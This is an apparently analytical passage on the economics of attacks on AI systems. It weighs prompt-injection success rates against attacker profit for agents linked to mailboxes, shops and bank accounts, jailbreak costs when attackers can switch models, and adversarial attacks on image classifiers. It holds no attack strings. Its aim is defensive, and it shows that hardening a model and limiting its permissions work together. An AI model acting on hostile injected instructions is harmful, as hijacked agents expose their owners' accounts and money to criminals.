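For prompt injection against the best commercial models, the success rate, p, has fallen. The evidence for this is good for known attacks and weaker for adaptive ones. But a lower p doesn't necessarily make an attack unprofitable. Suppose a criminal emails 100,000 people who use an agent, at a total cost of $100, and each success is worth $20. At a success rate of 1%, the criminal makes a profit of $19,900. At 0.1%, the profit is still $1,900. The rate would have to fall below 0.005% before the attack lost money. The $100 and the $20 are invented, but in cases like this a developer can cut the success rate tenfold and still not deter someone who sends injections in bulk.

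V, the value of a successful attack, has probably risen for the same agents because their owners have connected them to mailboxes, shops and bank accounts. A permission limit that cut this value from $20 to 50 cents would turn the $1,900 profit into a $50 loss. Hardening the model and limiting its permissions can therefore together stop an attack that neither measure would stop alone.

For jailbreaks, the attacker's cost, C, has risen sharply on the best-protected subjects and models. How much this helps depends on whether the attacker can switch to another model. Someone who wants help with malware can use whichever capable model is easiest to break, so they may pay only $58 even if two competing models cost more than $14,000 to break. Someone trying to hijack a particular company's agent has to attack the model that company uses.

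For image classifiers, C has fallen because attacks now need far fewer queries, while adversarial training lowers p only for owners who accept a loss of accuracy. This should favour attackers, but there is still little sign of criminals using such attacks.

Automation should make attacks cheaper for anyone who can use a capable model to devise them. So far the best measurements come from developers testing their own systems, and nobody has published comparable figures for what criminals spend. Developers' costs are also hard to compare with criminals' costs, because a company can spread the cost of hardening a model over millions of customers, while a criminal who finds one working injection can reuse it until somebody blocks it.
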